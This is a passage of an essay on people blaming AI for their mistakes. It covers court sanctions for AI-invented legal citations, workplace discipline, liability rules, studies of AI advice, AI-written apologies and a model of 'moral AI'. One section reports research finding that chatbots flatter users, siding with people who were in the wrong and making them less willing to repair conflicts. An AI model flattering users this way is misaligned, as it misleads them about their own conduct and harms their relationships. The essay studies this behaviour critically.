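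Lawyers who file AI-written documents are in the manager's position, except that they have a professional duty to check and a judge can punish them directly. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which courts found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. The database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the US, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

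More than half of the American entries involve people representing themselves. The 587 that involve lawyers include warnings as well as penalties, and only 116 record a professional sanction. Where the database lists a sum, the median is $3,000. An Ontario lawyer had to pay CA$31,150 in costs, the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to an expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

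Judges rarely excuse lawyers for not knowing that AI can invent cases. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes one judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had cited invented authorities. She blamed their "practice of blindly relying on technology", Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports.

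Buying a specialised product is no defence either. When a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, a federal appeals court said that the risk remains even with tools from trusted companies. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) supports the court's view. It found that AI legal research tools invented material 17 to 33 per cent of the time, even when they looked up real documents before answering. Similarly, a furniture firm's decision to license a chatbot would be poor evidence that its managers could trust the chatbot's advice without checking it.

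The penalty can depend heavily on how lawyers respond after the error is found. The table is based on Vaquill AI's summaries of court orders.

| Case | What the lawyers did about the error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca (2023) | Made false and misleading statements to the court | $5,000 |
| People v. Crabill (2023) | Noticed it, kept quiet, then falsely blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
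| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (2025–26) | Deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims based on them | $110,204.38 |
| Fletcher v. Experian (2026) | Was not forthcoming about it | $2,500 |
| LNU v. Blanche (2026) | Blamed typing mistakes | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |

ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* describes the last case, in which two immigration lawyers repeatedly denied that AI had produced the errors. The judges in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they first corrected their filings. The judges in the Fletcher case said something similar. Truthfully saying "the AI did it" can therefore help a lawyer as part of a confession, but it doesn't work as a defence.

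Crabill blamed an intern and the immigration lawyers blamed their typing, although they could all have blamed AI. They may have thought that an ordinary mistake, or someone else's, would look better than having trusted a chatbot. That would fit the experiment in which managers found a human expert more useful as a scapegoat than an AI system. But lawyers who immediately admit to using AI may receive only a warning and little attention, so well-known cases probably overrepresent those who lied.

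Admitting fault can help even a lawyer who did not write the document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two of them. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. A supervisor can't count on such leniency. In California, a federal judge fined Lenden Webb mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

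### Employees and their employers

An employee who blames AI usually has to persuade an employer rather than a judge. Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer interviewed for Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), advises employers to treat AI like any other work tool. She considers discipline appropriate when an employee knew the rules, ignored them and passed on a false answer without reviewing it, even if the employer had approved the tool. She sees the case differently if the employee followed the policy, used judgement and checked the answer, but a mistake still got through. She also advises employers to investigate each case and hear the employee's side rather than set a fixed punishment for each kind of mistake.

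This is one lawyer's advice, but it gives the manager's superior a reasonable way to judge her. She used the approved chatbot, which counts in her favor, but she dismissed a man without finding out what the code beside his absences meant. If the firm had trained her and required a human review before anyone acted on AI advice, it could discipline her fairly easily. Lapointe thinks discipline would be harder to justify without training or a policy.

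A policy can therefore protect an employer from its staff's excuses, and it may also protect the employer in court. In 2026, a judge in Delaware's Chancery Court fined a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger $2,500 for failing to verify an AI-assisted brief but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, which appears to discuss the same case, reports that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and that the fined lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee.

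That result seems fair for someone who helped to run the firm's AI programme. It would be less fair to an employee with a long list of rules and no time to follow them. Canadian HR Reporter cites an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, 43 per cent of whom said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. In the same survey, 41 per cent of heads of human resources believed many employees may not feel safe overriding AI. An employee who is afraid to override a system and is then blamed for its mistakes is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone. But the survey relied on self-reports, and some of those who took the blame may have deserved it.

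### Officials with a disputed choice

Public officials may want AI advice because they need a procedure they can defend. In August 2023, the school district of Mason City, Iowa, had to comply with a new state law against school library books that describe sex acts. Staff asked ChatGPT whether each book on a list of often-challenged titles contained such a description. The district then removed 19 titles, including Toni Morrison's Beloved and Margaret Atwood's The Handmaid's Tale.

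Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent, said that staff couldn't feasibly read every book and that the district had wanted a "defensible process". Her explanation includes both motives that researchers have tried to separate. Staff needed help with a task they had no time for, and they wanted to be able to show that they hadn't chosen the books by personal taste.

The process was a poor way to find out what the books contained. When Popular Science asked ChatGPT a similar question that month, ChatGPT classed only four of the 19 titles as explicit. The process also had mixed results as protection from blame. The district could tell the state that it had applied one test to every book on the list, but using ChatGPT also brought national attention to a decision that might otherwise have stayed local. Critics could still hold the staff responsible for the list, the wording of the question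 and the decision to trust the answers.

Exman's excuse also rested partly on the law, which the district had not written but had to follow. Kentucky's bail judges had a stronger version of this excuse because their legislature had adopted the recommendation itself. Iowa's legislature had required schools to remove certain books, but it had not told them to use a chatbot to identify those books.

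### Who pays, and how much

Courts that refuse to blame the AI still have to divide liability among the people and companies involved. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, who can then try to recover the others' shares.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loss of $100,000. Suppose the victim is 1 per cent at fault, defendant A 1 per cent and defendant B 98 per cent. The victim is owed $99,000. Under proportionate liability, A owes $1,000 and B owes $98,000, so the victim gets almost nothing if B is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from A.

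The choice of rule can matter more than the division of fault. In the case of the leaked novel, one mock juror's final division was 10 per cent to the novelist, 55 per cent to the provider and 35 per cent to the user. Another's was 25, 30 and 45 per cent, in the same order. The table shows how much the novelist would collect under each rule if the loss were $100,000 and the user had no money.

| Rule | First juror | Second juror |
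|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51 per cent at fault | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| No compensation if the victim was at all at fault | $0 | $0 |

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when jurors can't blame the AI and assign its share of the fault to a user with no money. It would not fully protect them when jurors assign that share to the victim, which is one reason the novelist collects $15,000 less under the second juror's division of fault than under the first's. The usual objection is that a company with a tiny share of the fault may have to pay almost all the damages. A provider facing that risk might raise its prices or stop serving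 small customers who couldn't pay their share.

A 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier AI Act uses a relative-fault rule, which divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the rule covers claims under the state's antidiscrimination law when certain automated systems have materially influenced an important decision. If a court found the developer 30 per cent at fault and the deployer 70 per cent for a $100,000 loss, their shares would be $30,000 and $70,000.

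The rule might matter to the salesman if he worked in Colorado and the illness behind his leave counted as a disability. The firm and the chatbot's provider would probably argue first about whether the law covers an ordinary chatbot. Neither could assign any of the loss to the chatbot itself, but the firm could argue that the provider should bear part of it because the chatbot had treated unexplained codes as truancy. The provider would reply that nobody had told the chatbot what the codes meant.

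### Whether the excuse survives outside court

People can keep using the excuse after a court rejects it. After losing in Munich, Google repeated in a public statement that "people can dig deeper and verify", as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) points out. The judges had rejected that defence, but Google may still have hoped it would persuade customers. This fits Scott and Lyman's view that an account's success depends on who hears it.

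The lawyers' cases also suggest that legal penalties have a limited effect. The number of decisions in Charlotin's database tripled in a little over nine months, while the press was reporting fines and suspensions. This doesn't prove that sanctions deter no one, because far more lawyers and litigants now use AI, opponents have learned to look for invented cases, and many of the filings predate the best-known penalties. Nobody can tell whether the rate of mistakes has risen or fallen without knowing how many filings involve AI. But the penalties have not made every lawyer check AI output, even though lawyers know that a judge and an opponent will read what they file.

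Most people who blame AI for a mistake never go to court over it. A manager who tells a colleague that the chatbot misread a spreadsheet risks no fine, and the colleague may well sympathise. Even when a dispute reaches court, the firm usually pays, so the manager may learn little from the judgment unless her employer disciplines her.

Killoran and Park argue that people will go on blaming AI whatever the law says, and that organisations should treat this blame as information about what went wrong. Someone who says they couldn't understand the system may be pointing to poor explanations, and someone who says they weren't allowed to overrule it may be pointing to a bad workplace rule. This is a sensible way to learn from an excuse without accepting it. If the manager said the firm had told her to follow the chatbot, her superior would learn something important about the firm, but if she said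 only that the chatbot had recommended dismissal, he would still want to know why she hadn't looked up the code.

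## Whether accepted deference changes norms of accountability and commitment

A superior who asks the manager why she didn't look up the leave code expects managers to check such things. If everyone at the firm acted on the chatbot's recommendations, he might not think to ask. He might instead ask a manager why she had kept a salesman on against the chatbot's advice. The firm's norms would then have changed, because norms are what people expect of one another and criticise one another for not doing.

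### How a habit could become a norm

Any change in norms of accountability would probably be gradual. At first, many people would follow AI advice, and those around them would come to expect it. Only those who went against the advice would then have to explain their choice. Eventually, people would accept "the chatbot recommended it" as a complete answer, without asking what the recommendation was based on.

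There is good evidence that asking AI for advice is already common, though people don't necessarily follow the advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) cites surveys that found that nearly a third of American teenagers talk to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", and that nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked it for relationship advice.

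There is much less evidence that audiences have come to expect deference. In the experiment about a new consultant, people expected to feel less regret about using an AI tool if colleagues or the boss usually used one, so common practice does seem to matter to them. Laypeople's standards for doctors had hardly changed by 2023, but that was early to expect a change.

People already sometimes have to explain why they didn't follow advice. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation but not for following it, and evaluators in the charity game penalized people more for ignoring good advice. But the evaluators treated human and AI advisers alike, so they were probably applying an old norm against ignoring advice. None of these experiments followed the same people or workplaces as AI became more common, so they can't show whether the demand for explanations is growing.

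People mostly don't yet accept naming a source as a substitute for giving reasons. Judges have fined lawyers who relied on AI citations, and survey participants blamed a bail judge no less when the judge had followed an algorithm. People may become stricter as they grow more familiar with AI. Once everybody knows that chatbots invent court cases, a lawyer who didn't check the citations has a worse excuse than before.

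*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest, and how it affects norms of honesty in the long run. It suggests experiments in which people and AI agents interact repeatedly. Surveying the same workplaces with the same questions every year would also help, particularly if the questions included what people would think of a colleague who ignored the AI.

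### Deferring to an answer and being persuaded by its reasons

Frequently following advice need not weaken accountability, because people can follow it in different ways. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish deferring to an adviser from being persuaded by the adviser's reasons. Most people who believe a physicist's statement that matter has more than four phases are deferring, since they haven't checked it. But if a friend tells you not to buy an expensive mountain bike because you will only ride it along five flat, paved miles to work, you can be persuaded by the reason itself, and then it no longer matters who gave it. People can also do both, giving some weight to the reasons and some to the adviser.

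Someone persuaded by reasons can answer for the choice afterwards. If the manager had decided to dismiss the salesman because he kept missing shifts without permission, she could say so, and he could reply that he had permission. She might also have realised beforehand that she didn't know whether he had permission. If she deferred to the chatbot, she has nothing to add to its recommendation, and his objection is really to the chatbot, which can't bear the consequences of being wrong.

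Deferring is often sensible because nobody can check everything they are told. A person who defers can still answer for the choice of adviser by explaining why that source deserved trust on that question. The manager could easily defend trusting the chatbot to count absences, but would find it much harder to defend trusting it to know what her firm's codes meant.

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain to find out which of these two things people do. In the first, 189 people judged six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants read an argument for either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, but the researchers attributed each one to either ChatGPT or a philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice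 attributed to ChatGPT influenced them about as much.

In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a system called AdviceAI questions of their own. Half of them got useless answers. One participant who asked about lazy teammates, for example, was advised to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. The group that got useless answers rated the advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the group that got sensible ones. AdviceAI then gave a sensible-looking argument about one of the dilemmas, which influenced both groups about equally. The participants seem to have judged the argument itself and ignored the quality of AdviceAI's earlier answers.

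The third experiment varied the reasons given for the advice. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants, with good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation without reasons moved judgements about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, while absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none.

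Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice when it seems good enough and contains no obvious warning signs. The results support the claim about warning signs better than the claim about deference. The published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved judgements by about 10 points, perhaps 3 more than a bare recommendation did. That difference could be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real effect of that size. The main reason to take $300 over $200 is also obvious, as were the reasons in the earlier trolley experiment. A bare recommendation may have made people give more weight to a reason they already had, and they could still have answered for the choice.

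Others can't easily tell whether someone deferred to a chatbot or was persuaded by it, because either way the person can repeat its reasons. Asking what would have changed the decision is a better test than asking for reasons. A manager who had weighed an employee's absences herself could say that approved leave would have changed her decision, while one who had deferred might have no answer.

### Shifting blame in a conversation

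Personal relationships have no fines or disciplinary hearings, and their norms depend on whom people blame and whether they make up afterwards. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, studied this before modern chatbots, using the short "smart replies" that messaging apps suggest. Students messaged a partner to discuss which of nine people should get the five places in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script, either reaching an agreement with the student or refusing to. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, a now discontinued app that offered AI replies.

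When the conversation failed, students who used WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5 per cent of the responsibility on average. Those who used Allo could also assign some to the AI, and gave their partner only 64 per cent, even though the partner had not sent any suggested replies. When the conversation succeeded, the partner's share was about 48 per cent with either app.

This is Elish's moral crumple zone in reverse, since the students put some of a person's blame on the machine. They also trusted the partner more. However, the shares had to total 100 per cent, and the AI's average share works out at about 16 per cent. If the AI's share had reduced both people's shares in proportion, the partner would have kept about 70 per cent and the student about 14. The students gave themselves 20 per cent, so they were not using the AI to excuse themselves. With 24 students in each of these groups, and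 two different apps, the finer differences mean little.

### Flattering advice and the willingness to make up

AI advice can also stop someone from seeing that they owe an apology. Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and others that newer models have since replaced. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

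The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a less flattering chatbot.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the conflict |
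|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply from "AI" or "a person" | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

(The changes compare people who got flattering replies with those who got the other kind.)

Flattery worked equally well whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it, but it worked better on those who thought the adviser was objective. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants still rated these replies as better and were more inclined to use the flattering AI again.

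AI replies that assure people they did nothing wrong offer, in Austin's terms, a justification more than an excuse. Someone who believes such a reply sees no reason to apologise and doesn't need anyone to share the blame. If many people got this reassurance after every quarrel, apologising less often might come to seem normal.

The experiments don't show how likely that is. They compared flattering replies with less flattering ones and had no group without advice, so some of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people more willing to apologise. If so, a franker chatbot could strengthen the norm. The effect was also smallest in the live chats, the most realistic setting, and the experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later did it.

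### A temporary shift in priorities

A chatbot may influence people's priorities even when it neither flatters them nor recommends anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for strangers facing three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without making recommendations. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

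After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers subtracted the average for social values, such as tradition and care for others, from the average for personal ones, such as independence and achievement. Compared with the group that read the summary, those who talked with a model shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal values. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone answered without AI.

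Participants mostly rated ambition and power higher, and their ratings of concern for others hardly fell. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra time to think may have contributed to the change. Rahman and colleagues did not score whether the advice became more self-interested. Their result is some evidence that a conversation can affect a decision made straight afterwards, but not that it has a lasting effect on values. Someone who consults a chatbot before every important decision might make each one under the same temporary influence, but the experiment did not test repeated use.

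### Apologies written with AI

Suppose the manager asks the chatbot to write her apology to the salesman. *Chatbot apologies* (2025), a philosophical paper about apologies that chatbots make on their own behalf, uses Nick Smith's account of a "categorical" apology. Such an apology acknowledges the facts and the harm, accepts responsibility, identifies the moral principles involved, recognises the victim as a moral agent and expresses unconditional regret. A bank's recorded apology to callers on hold does almost none of this.

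A chatbot could write a draft that covers every item on the list, but only the manager can accept responsibility for the dismissal. She can do that by reading the draft, agreeing with it and sending it as her own. If the draft says the chatbot misread the salesman's leave, it becomes an excuse again, and he may see it as an attempt to shift blame, as people did when a spokesperson expressed regret.

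The salesman may also wonder whether she means it. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to imagine a text message from a friend called John after a neighbourhood event they had organised together. Some messages carried a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of them. In the first experiment, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write such a message. The researchers calculated

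score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating),

so that a message with a score of 0.5 reveals nothing about the sender's character. An apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. A message blaming the recipient moved from 0.39 to 0.50, though that change could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI label |
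|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Khadpe and colleagues argue that AI help makes any message weaker evidence of character, so a kind message earns less credit and a cold one does less damage. They think this could explain why smart replies protected the partner in Hohenstein and Jung's experiment. There is good evidence that kind messages earn less credit, but the evidence that cold ones do less damage is weak because the small improvements for boasting and blaming were not statistically significant.

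An apology labelled as written with AI help still made John seem warmer than blaming did. Participants most often said he had used AI because he needed help finding the right words, and they rarely took it as a sign of bad character. ChatGPT had written all the messages, so the wording can't explain the difference between labelled and unlabelled ones. A person who didn't disclose the help would presumably get full credit, at least until someone found out. If people start to suspect AI help everywhere, even an apology written without it may lose some of its value.

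### Promises written or advised by AI

Who chose the words matters less for a promise than for an apology. Couples marry with vows they didn't write, and firms are bound by contracts their lawyers drafted. If a manager sends a former salesman a message promising him his job back, he can hold her to it even if a chatbot wrote it. She can't withdraw the promise by saying she hadn't read it properly, because he may already have turned down other work. Air Canada was likewise held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

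The salesman also has to judge whether she will keep her word, and AI help might count against her. A promise she had obviously struggled to write would be some evidence that she had thought about what keeping it would require of her. Khadpe and colleagues tested apologies, thanks, boasts and blame but not promises, so this is only a guess based on their results.

AI advice may also influence whether people think a promise should be kept. In the laptop dilemma, the seller has already made a promise to the uncle. The third experiment by Landes and colleagues used a scale from −50 (fully favouring the selfish option) to 50 (fully favouring the generous one). Participants who received advice with good reasons or no reasons moved from 25 to 17 on average, so they still leaned towards generosity. In the second experiment, generous advice moved people towards the generous option. None of the participants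 had made the promise themselves or had to face a disappointed uncle.

### How delegation can strengthen a commitment

So far, AI has mostly given people ways to loosen their obligations, but people can also use machines to make promises harder to break. Suppose a manager promises her staff that nobody will lose their job over approved medical leave. Her staff would have to trust her memory and good intentions. If the firm instead set up its software to block any dismissal based on approved leave, and no manager could override the block, the staff could rely on the software.

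Economists knew about this use of delegation long before chatbots. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes 1991 work by Fershtman and colleagues showing that people can cooperate where they otherwise would not if they act through agents whose contracts are public. In 2004, Tennenholtz showed that computer programs can do the same if each can read the other's code before deciding.

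To strengthen a commitment in this way, the machine must prevent the person from backing out, and the other side must know that it does. A chatbot that only gives advice can't do this, because its user is free to ignore it. An agent with a vague goal can't do it either, because the vagueness leaves room for the kind of denial that Köbis and colleagues studied. A fixed rule also has a drawback, since it applies even in cases nobody foresaw. By Davies's law, responsibility then lies with whoever chose the rule and could still change it.

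### A model in which moral AI undermines itself

Ao and Wu use their own model to study what happens to a population when some people bind themselves like this. The model uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one of their illustrations, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

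Some people in the model are selfish and always defect if they can. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation and will cooperate if they think the other player is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. Nobody can see which type anyone else is. If conditional cooperators make up only 40 per cent of the population, they can't be confident enough to cooperate, so everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1.

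Now each player acts through an AI, which the other player can identify. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unrestricted one leaves the choice to its user. Selfish people never choose the moral AI. A conditional cooperator who does choose it gains when paired with another conditional cooperator who has an unrestricted AI, because mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them (3 plus the satisfaction) and mutual defection only 1. When paired with a selfish person, they get 0 instead of 1. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators in the population and p the share of them who choose the moral AI. They are indifferent between the two AIs when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

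5x(1 − p) = 1 − x.

If x is 40 per cent, p is 70 per cent. The table shows the resulting payoffs, leaving out the extra satisfaction.

| Group | Share of population | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with moral AI | 28% | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperators with unrestricted AI | 12% | 1.56 |
| Selfish people | 60% | 2.12 |

With the moral AI, everyone does better than their previous payoff of 1, but selfish people gain most because they can exploit anyone who uses it. The model assumes that types with higher payoffs become more common over time, as in biological evolution. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, and fewer of them find the moral AI worthwhile. When they make up 20 per cent of the population, only a fifth of them use it. When they fall to one sixth, nobody uses it and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators would have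 remained at 40 per cent, because nobody could have exploited them.

Ao and Wu also tried changing the assumptions. If players can identify the other player's AI only 80 per cent of the time, the decline stops at about 21 per cent instead of 17, since a commitment that others can't see is less useful and fewer people make it. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, the decline goes slightly further. Letting people refuse to play changes the results most. Everyone may then adopt the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't, so selfish people lose their advantage. But the model also allows outcomes in which they keep it.

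A model like this is useful for showing that a surprising result follows from its assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions are true or how fast anything would happen. Ao and Wu present no data on real users. People acquire their values from parents, friends, religion and law as well as from seeing what benefits them. Players in the model also have no reputations, whereas real cheats often lose customers and friends. The moral AI cooperates even with a partner who is visibly free to cheat. A sensible designer might avoid this by having it cooperate only with partners who are similarly bound.

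The model also differs from the experiments on flattery and value priorities because no individual becomes less moral. The population changes only because selfish people become more common. No one in the model blames anyone else or asks for an explanation, so it concerns norms of commitment, not accountability. Once many people use AI agents to trade or negotiate, researchers could test the model's central step by checking whether people with restricted agents earn less than those they deal with, and whether they then switch to unrestricted agents.
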